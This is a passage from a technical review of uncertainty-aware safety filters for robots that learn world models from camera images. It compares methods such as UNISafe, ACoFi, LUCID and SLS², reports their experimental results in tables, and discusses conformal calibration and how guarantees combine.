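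The uncertainty score $u$ is the epistemic part of the ensemble's total uncertainty. Seo and colleagues compute it with a variant of entropy that has an exact formula for bell curves. For two networks that predict one quantity with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and with means $\Delta$ apart, the formula reduces to

$u = 1 - \log_2\!\left(1 + e^{-\Delta^2/(4\sigma^2)}\right)$

in bits. Two predictions that lie 20 centimetres apart score 0.97 if each network expects a scatter of 5 centimetres. They score only 0.17 if each expects a scatter of 20 centimetres, because the networks then largely agree that the outcome is hard to predict.

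The score is assigned to the step the robot takes rather than the state it reaches, because after the imaginary jump the car is in an ordinary place and its latent state looks normal. In a version of the car test with no recorded failures, Seo and colleagues tried a detector that measured only how unusual the predicted states were. The resulting fallback policy kept the car safe in 64% of runs, compared with 97% when they used $u$.

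Next, the filter needs a threshold $\epsilon$ above which a step counts as unfamiliar. Because successive steps are not exchangeable, the calibration treats each whole recording as one example. For Jenga it worked as follows:

1. Keep 30 recordings out of the training data.
2. For each one, find the score that 90% of its steps do not exceed.
3. Sort the 30 results and take the 28th smallest as the threshold.

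A new recording of the same kind then has at least a 90% chance of keeping at least 90% of its steps at or below the threshold. Setting the threshold from the highest score in each recording would cover every step, but Seo and colleagues found that noise in the scores then pushed the threshold too high to catch unfamiliar steps.

Like most conformal thresholds, this one limits false alarms but does not guarantee how many unfamiliar steps the filter will catch. Even the limit on false alarms is loose. It allows them on up to a tenth of all steps, or one and a half per second at the Jenga cameras' 15 images a second, and the filter overrides the robot each time. The choice of threshold matters a great deal. When Seo and colleagues raised it by 0.3 in the car test, the filter classified more than half of the unsafe states as safe.

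The threshold then enters the margin:

$\tilde g = \min\{\, g(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u) \,\}$

The constant $\kappa$ puts the two terms on a similar scale. The margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if the step into the state was too unfamiliar. The reachability computation is unchanged except that this margin replaces $g$. The value is the lowest margin along the way, so it stays negative after a step that is too unfamiliar, even if the model imagines a safe outcome from there. The value also turns negative early, in any state from which every course of action leads to one kind of failure or the other.

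At run time, the filter checks the uncertainty of the proposed action and the safety value of the predicted next state. If either check fails, the fallback policy takes over. An optional rule halts the robot when even the fallback's action is too unfamiliar. In a Jenga demonstration, the robot carried on when the target block had a new colour but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

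### Does adding uncertainty prevent failures?

For the car with 50 random recordings, UNISafe cut the share of unsafe states classified as safe from 30% to 5%. From 181 hard starting states, in which the car faced the obstacle but could still avoid it, its fallback policy kept the car safe 82% of the time, compared with 63% for the plain filter. But over all roughly 10,000 safe starting states, the plain filter did marginally better, at 98% compared with 97%.

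The largest test used a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 recordings of safe and unsafe attempts. Each row of the table covers 1,000 random starts.

| Filter | Finished safely | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Conservative offline learning (CQL) | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
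| Conservative offline learning with imagined data (COMBO) | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| Latent filter, successful recordings only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe with aleatoric uncertainty | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| UNISafe with data density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

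UNISafe failed half as often as the unfiltered policy and a third less often than the plain latent filter. The variant that used total uncertainty failed slightly less often than UNISafe, though a gap of two percentage points over 1,000 runs could be chance. That variant also left 28% of the tasks unfinished. Seo and colleagues attribute its excessive caution to an uncertainty measure that did not separate ordinary randomness from lack of knowledge.

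UNISafe's advantage is smaller over the filter that learned only from successful recordings. Out of a hundred tasks, it completed one more, failed at eight fewer and left seven more incomplete, so it mostly turned failures into timeouts. That is worthwhile if a failure means broken crockery, but not if the robot can simply try again.

CQL and COMBO, two general methods for learning from recordings, lower the estimated value of any action that the recordings do not support, without first estimating how uncertain the model is. COMBO overrode more than half of the actions, but runs still failed as often as with no filter. According to Seo and colleagues, the penalty distorts the values so that zero no longer marks the edge of the safe set. They also took the common approach of training a task policy whose reward includes a penalty for uncertainty, and it failed in 63% of runs. Filtering its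 actions with UNISafe reduced failures to 26%, with 33% of runs unfinished.

Results with other task policies and with blocks of different size, weight and friction support the same conclusion. The imitation policy in the table learned from 200 safe demonstrations.

| Task policy and blocks | Failed, no filter | Failed, plain latent filter | Failed, UNISafe | Unfinished, UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
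| Imitation, normal blocks | 44% | 51% | 15% | 28% |
| Reinforcement learning, harder blocks | 52% | 49% | 22% | 14% |
| Imitation, harder blocks | 58% | 62% | 31% | 31% |

The imitation policy failed more often with the plain filter than without it, so a fallback that relies on invented outcomes can be worse than no fallback.

For the real Jenga tower, the world model learned from 720 recordings, 90 of them failures. Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 action sequences that had each toppled the tower. It fell again in 82% of the replays with the plain latent filter, which they had set to intervene sooner than usual, and in 8% with UNISafe. UNISafe overrode 19% of the actions, so it did not keep the tower up just by freezing the arm. Because the replayed attempts had all failed, the test showed only whether the tower stayed up and did not measure how often the robot completed a move. The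 blocks started in the same arrangement each time, apart from small shifts.

UNISafe may still allow an action with a one-in-ten chance of a spill, because it averages over outcomes that the networks agree are possible. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses UNISafe's uncertainty margin and adds a network that shifts the world model's prediction towards other plausible next states.

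### When the unfamiliar is harmless

UNISafe assumes that everything unfamiliar is a failure, which was false in the car test. The car could often avoid the obstacle by driving out of the square that the recordings covered. This was safe but unfamiliar, so UNISafe would have penalised it. Seo and colleagues switched off the penalty outside the square by hand, using the car's true position. An engineer with a kitchen robot could not do the same without knowing in advance which unfamiliar situations are harmless.

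The assumption is most useful when the data contain few failures. Seo and colleagues varied how many random recordings they added to 1,000 careful ones. The table shows the average of each filter's accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states, so guessing would score 50%.

| Random recordings | Recorded steps that were failures | Plain latent filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 84% |
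| 10 | 0.4% | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 6.7% | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 97% | 97% |

With no failures to learn from, the plain filter was useless and UNISafe was fairly good. With 500 random recordings, the two performed equally well. Using uncertainty made up for the lack of crash data, but gave no further benefit once that data was available. Recording 500 reckless drives is easy in a simulator. A real arm would have to make a mess to collect similar data, and nobody would want to cause a failure such as a fall down the stairs just to record it.

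A robot that always steers back to familiar situations will never learn that some unfamiliar ones are safe. Seo and colleagues suggest using the uncertainty score as a reward for exploration. This would send the robot towards the steps that the filter forbids, so another safeguard would have to protect it while it explores. UNISafe does not detect the opposite error, in which the model is wrong about a situation that the ensemble treats as familiar, and later tests have found such cases.

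### Failure sets given as a picture

In all of these filters, the failure set is fixed after training. If a robot's owner wants it to keep crumbs off a different part of the table, someone has to label new images and solve the safety problem again. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user supply a picture of the outcome to avoid.

A classifier that only separates safe states from failures cannot measure how close the robot is to the outcome shown in an arbitrary image. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a small network, the projector, to turn latent states into codes whose similarity reflects closeness. The training labels determine which images count as similar. For a sweeping task, two images are similar if the objects are in similar places on the table, regardless of where the arm is. They then run reachability analysis in the world model's imagination, using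 a randomly chosen recorded image as the forbidden outcome each time, so that one filter learns to avoid any of them. They use conformal prediction on labelled pairs of images to set the threshold at which a state is too similar to the forbidden image.

In the toy car simulation, the filter was given 50 different forbidden positions. Its fallback policy kept the car safe from 92.4% of the starting states in which safety was possible. A latent filter built for one fixed obstacle scored 90.8% on that obstacle, so the flexibility does not seem to reduce performance much. The calibration also adjusted how much distance the car kept. When the labels defined "too close" as 30, 40 or 50 centimetres, the car's closest approach averaged 38, 48 and 57 centimetres, respectively.

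The projector has to discard information, but the filter still needs that information. When Agrawal and colleagues gave the filter only the projected codes, the share of safe runs fell to 50.4%, because the codes lacked details such as the car's heading. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes the general problem. If a safe state and an unsafe one share a latent state, the filter must treat both the same way, so it either allows a failure or blocks a safe action.

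Agrawal and colleagues tested a real arm that swept small objects with a brush, replaying 30 sweeps that headed for a forbidden area. Fewer than 2% of the measured distances fell below the limit. They also trained three fixed filters for three areas of the table, then chose a forbidden area between two of those areas. AnySafe recognised it from a picture, but none of the fixed filters did. The method covers only pictures like those in the world model's training data. Its safety equation has no uncertainty term, so a picture of something new would not produce a warning.

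### Failure sets given in words

Specifying a constraint with a sentence is easier than supplying a picture. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) train one filter that takes camera images and an instruction such as "avoid the milk box". The filter receives both through the internal features of π0.5, a vision-language-action model. They tested it on simulated tasks with 50 scenes each and compared it with separate filters that each enforced one constraint.

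| Task | Measure | No filter | Separate filters | One language filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | Hit a forbidden object | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| Moving a block | Task completed | 100% | 54% | 40% |
| Wiping a table | Hit a forbidden object | 84% | 58% | 72% |
| Wiping a table | Dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks | Picked blocks in the stated order | 0% | 74% | 80% |

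In the stacking task, the unfiltered controller always reached for the nearest block, which the researchers had made sure was the wrong one. The language filter corrected this mistake most of the time, but it was much less effective at preventing collisions. On the wiping task, it prevented nearly all of the cleaning, and the robot still hit a forbidden object in 72% of scenes.

Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether the filter responded to the words or just avoided every object. They placed two objects in each scene, named one as forbidden and steered the arm towards each in turn. In the block-moving task, the arm hit the forbidden object in 26% of runs and touched the permitted one in 74%, so the words clearly had an effect. When both objects were new to the filter, the figures were 52% and 60%, so most of the difference disappeared.

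Training such a filter requires a failure label for every combination of scene and sentence. Tabbara and colleagues took theirs from the simulator's exact distances, which are not available in a real kitchen. As a substitute, they tested eleven vision-language models on 250 images that showed a violation and 250 that did not. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, classified 95.2% of the safe images correctly but detected only 56.4% of the violations. Five of the others detected fewer than 10%, so a filter trained on labels like these would learn to treat many failures as safe.

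## When the model is wrong but confident

Suppose engineers train five networks to predict how the cart slows down, using only recordings from a dry floor. Each network learns that full braking slows the cart by 2 metres per second every second. The cart then rolls onto ice, where full braking slows it only half as quickly. The networks have no data that would lead them to different predictions, so their disagreement stays close to zero.

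As before, the switching filter lets the cart hold its speed of 2 metres per second until it is 1.1 metres from the wall. On ice the cart needs 2 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall at about 1.3 metres per second. After 0.2 seconds of braking, the model predicts a speed of 1.6 metres per second but the cart measures 1.8, so it has slowed by half the predicted amount. A single network would have been enough to detect the error, but only once the cart had braked, because at constant speed the cart moves as the model predicts with or without ice.

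Berger and colleagues note that engineers usually treat agreement between latent ensembles as a sign that the model matches the world. Khan and Šiljak point out that this assumes a change in the world will make the model's input look unfamiliar, though ice, for example, may not. In their block-pushing simulation, an alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of the runs on a slippery floor, below its false-alarm rate of 5%. When they gave the block a sudden shove, the one-step prediction error jumped to five times its normal size, but disagreement did not change.

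Several groups therefore base their methods on the observed error. *TRIAGE* (2026) keeps an ensemble but detects changed dynamics from its prediction error instead of from disagreement among its members. It is harder to decide how cautious a safety filter should be for a given error.

### Adjusting the threshold

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, leave the learned safety value as it is and change how high it must be before the filter allows an action. Their method, ACoFi, repeats these steps:

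1. Before each action, record $Q$, the safety value that the network assigns to taking that action in the current latent state $z$.
2. After the action, encode the new camera image as $z'$ and compute what the value should have been, using the discounted safety equation: $R = (1-\lambda)\,g(z) + \lambda \min\{g(z), V(z')\}$.
3. If $Q$ was higher than $R$, the estimate was too optimistic, and the difference is the score. Otherwise the score is zero.
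4. Use adaptive conformal inference to turn the history of scores into an allowance $q$.
5. Let the next task action through only if $Q \geq q + \lambda\varepsilon + (1-\lambda)\,g(z)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small reserve. Otherwise use the fallback policy.

This works on the icy cart. When the cart starts to brake, its value is 0.10 metres, which full braking should preserve. One step later, the cart is 0.72 metres from the wall and moving at 1.8 metres per second, and the dry-floor formula gives −0.09. Ignoring the discount, the score is the difference, 0.19. The formula is wrong on ice, but its value still drops because the cart is closer to the wall and moving faster than planned.

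Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a toy car whose speed and steering varied at random, although both had been exact in training. They counted the steps on which the safety value fell below the reserve. When the speed varied, a fixed threshold averaged 3.8 such steps per run of about 600, and ACoFi averaged 2.0. When the steering varied, ACoFi reduced the average from 4.8 to 1.7. The fallback took over more often with ACoFi, on 22 to 26 steps per run instead of 14 to 18.

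A harder simulation, with randomly placed obstacles, shows what filtering cost:

| Filter | Steps with a negative safety value, per 1,000 | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, 20% target | 36 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, 10% target | 20 | 0.8 |

ACoFi is clearly better than the fixed threshold here, but both filters give up most of the goals. Both tests also measure safety with the learned value, so they do not show how often the car hit something. The guarantee also covers only the learned value. In the long run, the next safety value falls below ACoFi's predicted bound on no more than the target share of steps. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee, and they do not certify that the fallback is safe.

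### Comparing predictions with observations

Cao and Bansal object that ACoFi checks the value network against itself. If the network learned its values from a wrong world model, its estimates before and after an action can be wrong together. Their own filter measures the world model's error directly:

1. Encode the latest camera image as a latent state $z_t$ and measure its distance from the state the model had predicted, $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert$.
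2. Add this error to a record of recent errors, and use adaptive conformal inference to choose a radius $q$ that should cover the next one.
3. Predict the next latent state under the task policy's proposed action.
4. Search the ball of that radius around the prediction for the state with the lowest safety value.
5. Allow the action only if even that value is above the threshold. Otherwise use the fallback policy.

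The search solves

$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min\{\,V(z) : \lVert z - \hat z_{t+1}\rVert \leq \min(q,\, q_{\max})\,\}$

The cap $q_{\max}$ keeps the search away from latent states that don't correspond to anything physical. Cao and Bansal set it by conformal prediction on whole recordings. Each run starts with the radius at the cap, so the robot is most cautious before it has seen any errors. The radius shrinks if the model proves accurate.

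Cao and Bansal first tested their filter on the toy car, adding a slippery zone where it drove 1.5 times as fast as in any of the 1,500 training recordings. In the drive they show, the car entered the zone at step 10. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps because the value network rated the car as getting safer, and the car crashed. The car also crashed with UNISafe, which treats high ensemble disagreement as a failure. UNISafe's uncertainty score stayed below the threshold until the collision, and a map of the score over positions and headings shows no visible difference between the inside and outside of the zone. The latent prediction error rose sharply when the car entered the zone, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered it clear. This drive shows how the signals behave but doesn't give a failure rate.

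The second test used a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Cao and Bansal ran it with the world model's ordinary errors, then with errors they induced by changing the model's time step or feeding it images two or four steps old. With ordinary errors, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others'. With induced errors, it had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the plain latent filter.

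UNISafe had the fewest failures under the induced errors, but it often stalled because its ensemble kept classifying the arm's situation as unfamiliar, which triggered the fallback repeatedly. Cao and Bansal suspect that a task with more contact and more varied movement produces more disagreement within the ensemble. The same kind of score that was too low to protect the car was high enough here to keep interrupting the arm's task. Their own filter also left more runs unfinished under the induced errors, because it pulled the arm back from the vase and the task policy had not learned how to resume from there.

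### The tomato experiments

Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real arm tipping a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded action sequences, half of which had originally missed the bin, and counted how many of the failures each filter prevented. They ran 40 replays for each filter under each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs.

In familiar conditions, every filter prevented many failures. When the recorded action jerked the tomato out of the pan, the plain latent filter and ACoFi prevented few. UNISafe did well because the jerk was unlike its training data. The new filter also did well.

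In the third condition, the world model received images that were ten steps old, or two-thirds of a second at the robot's 15 steps per second. The best competing method made 50% fewer rescues than Cao and Bansal's filter. In the run they show, UNISafe's score barely responded. Cao and Bansal suggest that old images are still familiar, so the networks' predictions agree even though they no longer fit. This comparison leaves out UNISafe's main weakness, stalling, because replays follow a fixed action sequence and cannot stall as the simulated arm did.

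The search more than doubles the computing time, to about 40 milliseconds per step, which still fits within the 67 available. The theorem behind the radius is weak at the settings used on the real arm. With 75% probability, it limits the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius to

$0.2 + 0.25 + \frac{17}{T}$

over $T$ steps. For a ten-second run that comes to 56%. The theorem also needs the run to resemble the calibration recordings. Cao and Bansal describe the method as reactive and without a formal safety guarantee. The case for it rests on the rescues.

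### Planning for bad but plausible outcomes

A robot serving a fried egg from a spatula cannot see how much oil is under the egg. The same tilt may slide the egg onto the plate or flip it over, and by the time the prediction error shows which, the egg has left the spatula. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, by Seo and Bajcsy, presents LUCID, a method that brings back the opponent from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to deal with such cases.

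For the cart on a dusty floor, the opponent could take away up to 0.4 metres per second squared of braking. Nobody knows the equivalent limit in a latent space. LUCID derives it from the world model's predictions, which are probability distributions over the next latent state. The opponent may replace the predicted distribution with another if the two are close in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The new distribution must also rarely produce latent states that a density model classifies as out-of-distribution. Conformal prediction on held-out recordings sets both limits.

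Reinforcement learning then trains the opponent and the fallback policy against each other, so that the safety value satisfies

$V(z) = \min\{\, g(z),\ \max_u \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(z,u)} \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim p}[V(z')] \,\}$

where $\mathcal{P}(z,u)$ is the set of distributions the opponent may choose. All of this happens before the robot starts work. At run time, the filter only checks whether the value of the proposed action is positive.

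Seo and Bajcsy tested the limits on a toy car that random pushes could move by up to 0.3 metres per second in each direction. They could compute the true safe set for this car on a grid and compare their results with it.

| Filter | Safe states refused | Unsafe states allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain latent filter | 0% | 34% |
| LUCID | 2% | 7% |
| LUCID with half the KL limit | 0.1% | 27% |
| LUCID with twice the KL limit | 73% | 1% |
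| LUCID without the density limit | 76% | 0% |
| LUCID with straight-line distance instead of KL | 0.1% | 25% |

If the opponent has too much freedom, it produces disasters that could not really happen, and the filter then refuses most safe states. The last row is also relevant to Cao and Bansal's method, whose ball uses straight-line distance between latent states. In a variant where the steering sometimes reversed, straight-line distance erred in the other direction, and the filter refused 79% of safe states. Cao and Bansal's ball covers a single step and adjusts to observed errors, so these distance errors may affect it less.

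In a larger simulation, a robot arm had to tilt one block so that a second block slid onto a third. The weight, friction and bounciness of the sliding block changed from run to run, and the robot could not see them. Each pair of figures covers 2,000 runs with one of two task policies.

| Filter | Safe success, reinforcement learning | Failed, reinforcement learning | Safe success, imitation | Failed, imitation |
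|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% | 55% | 42% |
| Plain latent filter | 45% | 54% | 56% | 40% |
| Worst of several sampled predictions | 46% | 50% | 46% | 48% |
| LUCID without the density limit | 0% | 43% | 0% | 11% |
| LUCID | 73% | 19% | 63% | 24% |

Planning for the worst of a few sampled predictions barely helped, probably because so few samples usually miss rare bad outcomes. LUCID searches for those outcomes directly.

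Seo and Bajcsy then replayed 100 successful demonstrations under 20 different physics settings. LUCID cut failures from 47% to 11%, but the success rate rose only from 33% to 34%, so most of the failures it prevented became unfinished tasks.

For the real egg, they covered the spatula with different kinds of tape to vary the friction, and replayed 50 recordings on each of three surfaces. Failures fell from 44% to 13%. LUCID can also help a robot choose between plans. In another test, a vision-language-action model proposed eight short plans at a time, and the robot carried out the one with the best worst-case outcome. The success rate rose from 35% (7 of 20 trials) to 70% (14 of 20), but with so few trials the size of the gain is uncertain. Choosing by the world model's ordinary predictions did no better than the unaided policy, which agrees with Bolla's finding that such predictions rank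 actions poorly.

LUCID would probably not save the icy cart. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\Delta$ apart, the KL divergence is $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so a limit of 2 lets the opponent shift the prediction by two standard deviations. If the model predicts braking of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the opponent can lower it only to 1.8. Braking on ice is 1.0, ten standard deviations away. The allowed shift is proportional to the model's predicted standard deviation, which is small when the model is confidently wrong. The toy car's training recordings already contained the random pushes, so its model had learned to account for them. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that LUCID cannot recover outcomes the world model never learned to represent. UNISafe's ensemble score, which LUCID keeps in its safety margin, may also stay low on ice.

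### Error bounds in a planner that works from images

LUCID, like Cao and Bansal's filter, relies on a learned safety value, which may be wrong. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) do without one. Their method plans a few steps ahead and surrounds the plan with a tube that should contain the real latent state. Their world model is small enough for this. For a task in which two arms carry a rope, the latent state has 24 numbers, 12 from the image and 12 for how those are changing.

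Nath and colleagues set the size of the tube using the model's errors on held-out recordings. They first fit an ellipsoid to the errors, so that directions in which the model is usually accurate get a narrower bound. They then use conformal prediction to scale it. To keep the total risk over a ten-step plan below 10%, they allow each step a 1% chance of an error outside the ellipsoid. The planner chooses the path together with the corrections the robot will make when it drifts, and requires the whole tube to stay within the constraints and the region covered by the calibration data.

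A classifier on the latent states defines the constraints. Nath and colleagues calibrate it on simulated images that show a violation, so the threshold limits how many violations it misses. This is an advantage over most of the detectors described so far.

The planner, SLS², was tested in simulation on 35 start-goal pairs per task. In one task, an arm carried a cube without lifting its gripper above 9 centimetres. In the other, two arms moved a rope past an obstacle.

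| Method | Cube: stayed safe | Cube: safe and finished | Rope: stayed safe | Rope: safe and finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 94% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Same planner without the tube | 31% | 28% | 69% | 61% |
| Plain latent filter | 0% | 0% | 37% | 37% |

The second row is the most informative because it isolates the effect of the error bound. A planner that included the constraints but assumed its model was accurate violated them in most of the cube runs. On a third task, which required keeping one joint of an arm out of a forbidden range, all three methods stayed safe in every run.

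The proof shows that the real latent state stays inside the tube for the length of one plan, with at least the chosen probability, if errors during operation resemble those in the calibration data. That data came from expert recordings rather than the planner's own behaviour, and ice would break the assumption immediately. For the rope, Nath and colleagues also set the allowed error rate at 40%, so the perfect safety record there is partly due to caution elsewhere in the method or to luck. Planning took 0.36 seconds per step for the cube and 0.65 for the rope, while the training recordings for both tasks had a step every 0.05 seconds. The only version they tested on real arms had no constraints or tube.

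### Time to react or room to spare

A cart that learns from its errors must make one while it still has room to stop. On ice, it must start braking at least 2 metres from the wall, but a filter that relies on the dry-floor model does not brake until 1.1 metres. The cart could tap its brakes earlier to test the floor, much as Johansson and colleagues' arm makes a probing movement before handling an object of unknown weight. After a tap at 2.4 metres, the cart would be 2.02 metres from the wall and moving at 1.8 metres per second, and it would need 1.62 metres to stop. On a dry floor, the tap would have almost no drawback.

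Tapping the brakes does not help if the ice begins 1.5 metres from the wall. The cart would test its brakes on dry floor, get the expected result and carry on. Only a cart that had planned for ice from the start would be safe, and it would have to drive more slowly on every dry floor. At 1.5 metres from the wall, its highest safe speed would be 1.73 metres per second instead of 2.45. Someone would also have had to include ice in the worst case, either as a number or as recordings of icy floors.

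The reactive filter suited the slippery car and the thrown tomato because the prediction error appeared early enough for the robot to act. With the egg, the error may appear only as the egg flips. A robot that faces both kinds of danger could use both methods, with observed errors setting the limits on the opponent. Seo and Bajcsy list adaptive calibration as a possible improvement to LUCID, but their limits stay fixed once the robot starts work.

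*LBA-CBF* (2026) describes an intermediate approach for robots whose state can be measured. Its filter evaluates a barrier condition under several candidate models of the dynamics, and uses the robot's most recent movements to account for changes such as a new load or different friction. For the cart, the candidates might be models of dry, damp and icy floors. One braking step on ice would be strong evidence against the dry-floor model, and the filter could switch to the icy-floor model without having to learn it first, provided that one of the candidates was close enough to the real floor.

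## What the combination guarantees and what it costs

A worst-case guarantee means the robot stays safe under every disturbance within a stated bound, while a statistical guarantee allows failures up to a stated rate. Each holds only under set conditions, so Hsu and colleagues reject the complaint that such guarantees are promises of absolute safety. Makers of driverless cars call these conditions the operational design domain, which might include certain roads, weather and hours of the day.

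### Chains of guarantees

A robot that feeds learned estimates into a safety calculation usually depends on both kinds of guarantee. Suppose the cart's camera places the wall to within 10 centimetres in 99% of runs, and its brakes deliver at least 1.8 metres per second squared in 99% of runs. A reachability calculation proves that the cart will stop in time whenever both bounds hold. The proof has no exceptions, but either bound may fail, so the cart is left with a guarantee of stopping in 98% of runs. In general, if bound $i$ fails with probability at most $\delta_i$, the risks add up:

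$P(\text{failure}) \leq \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_m$

The same sum applies when a robot meets one hazard after another. If it has a 1% chance of missing each hazard, its chance of missing at least one of 20 can be as high as 20%. If the misses are independent, the chance is 18%. If they all have one cause, such as a camera that fogs up on one day in a hundred, the chance is only 1%, but the robot misses all 20 hazards on that day.

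To keep the total probability of a miss below 1% whatever the cause, engineers would have to limit the probability of each miss to 0.05%. Conformal prediction would then need at least 1,999 held-out examples instead of 99. For commercial aircraft, Hobbs and colleagues cite a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours. A conformal threshold with an error rate of one in a billion would need almost a billion held-out examples.

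In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component guarantees something about its output provided that its input meets certain assumptions. Adding up the risks is valid only if each component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumptions. The threshold in UNISafe does not meet this condition. The safety calculation requires accurate predictions for every step that scores below the threshold, but the calibration limits only false alarms, not the number of wrong predictions that score below it.

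A component can work exactly as intended and still cause harm. The requirements for Auto GCAS forbid an automatic recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause an accident.

### How intervening undoes the calibration

A conformal threshold assumes that new data resemble the calibration data, but a filter that acts on the threshold changes the data. Suppose the cart braked gently in 80% of the calibration steps and hard in the other 20%. The threshold covers the model's error in 97% of the gentle steps and 62% of the hard ones, which gives 90% overall. Then the filter starts overriding the task policy with hard braking, and the proportions reverse. Coverage falls to

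$0.2 \times 0.97 + 0.8 \times 0.62 = 69\%$

although neither the cart nor its model has changed.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured this effect on 192 recorded steps of a real robot arm that picked, pushed and folded things. They kept the world model the same but drew calibration steps mostly from small movements and test steps mostly from large ones, where the model's errors were larger. In the most extreme case, a threshold meant to cover 90% of errors covered only 55%.

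They repaired it by giving more weight to calibration steps that resemble what the robot will do next. For a state $s$ and action $a$, the weight is

$w(s,a) = \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$

where $d$ is how often the robot visits the state and $\pi$ is how often it then takes the action. In the cart example, each hard-braking step would count four times and each gentle one a quarter. Exact weights brought coverage back to 91.0%, and weights estimated by a classifier brought it to 90.9%. The price was precision, because 500 weighted examples carried only as much information as 73 ordinary ones.

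Weighting can't help when the filter takes the robot somewhere the recordings don't cover, because the denominator is then zero. The test also used recorded movements, with no filter operating. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that such weights are hard to compute in high-dimensional spaces, and that this has limited their practical use.

Engineers could instead recalibrate with the filter running, but the new threshold would alter the filter's behaviour and make the new calibration out of date as well. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) deals with this by adding a margin at every update:

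$r_{\text{new}} = q_{\text{old}} + \beta\, \lVert \pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}} \rVert$

The safety radius $r$ is the old threshold $q$ plus an allowance for how much the policy has changed. The constant $\beta$ bounds how strongly a change in policy can affect the errors, and someone has to supply it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar allowance with barrier conditions. People and vehicles may also react to the robot's new behaviour, so *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) repeats the calibration as they do. Dixit and colleagues avoided the problem by calibrating on the worst camera position in each room, which made the margins larger.

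### Testing the finished product

Another approach is to treat the learned safe set and its fallback policy as one object and test them together, so that nobody has to add up the errors of the parts. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, draw $N$ random starting states from the learned safe set, simulate the fallback policy from each and count the failures, $k$. They then look for an unsafe share $\epsilon$ that satisfies

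$\beta \geq \sum_{j=0}^{k} \frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\,(1-\epsilon)^{N-j}\,\epsilon^{j}$

The sum is the probability of seeing at most $k$ failures if a share $\epsilon$ of the set were unsafe. If its limit $\beta$ is tiny, the true share is almost certainly below $\epsilon$. If 688 simulated runs produce no failures, we can be 99.9% confident that at most 1% of the set is unsafe. With three failures in 688 runs, the upper bound on the unsafe share rises to about 1.9%.

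An earlier method could certify only sets that produced no failures, so a few bad states could make the certified set very small. Lin and Bansal allowed some failures, and in a simulation of three cars avoiding one another, lowering the certified safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the certified set by 45%. For a simulated rocket that had to land without entering forbidden airspace, they could certify nothing at 99.99% until they retrained the network on the outcomes of its own simulated runs.

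Learned filters need this kind of test. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), a learned barrier function kept a simulated vehicle safe in only 46.4% of 1,000 runs.

A certificate from simulation is only as reliable as the simulator. Lin and Bansal had equations for their cars and rocket, and they left worst-case disturbances to future work. A robot that works from images may have no simulator other than its world model. As Cao and Bansal point out, such a model only approximates the real world, so a filter could pass every test in the model and still fail on the robot.

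The result also depends on where the starting states come from. If the unsafe 0.01% of a set consists of fast approaches to a wall, a robot whose job is to drive up to walls will meet those states far more often than they appeared in the random sample. In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their certificates apply to the states they sampled, not to the states a robot visits in use. Their method certifies a small region in advance and tries to extend it near the robot's current position as the robot moves. It needs just 158 simulated runs per certificate because it accepts a 10% risk. In a simulated drone race, it succeeded more often than the controllers they compared it with.

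Testing the whole system together can also make the certified safe set smaller than necessary. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) considers a car that must work out whether the person crossing ahead is walking or riding a Segway. Once the car is confident, its safety filter plans for fewer possible movements. If the car guesses badly in some situations, a test of the whole system attributes those failures to the filter, and the safe set shrinks everywhere. Hu instead verifies and uses the filter only where the guess should be reliable, which certified a significantly larger safe set in simulation.

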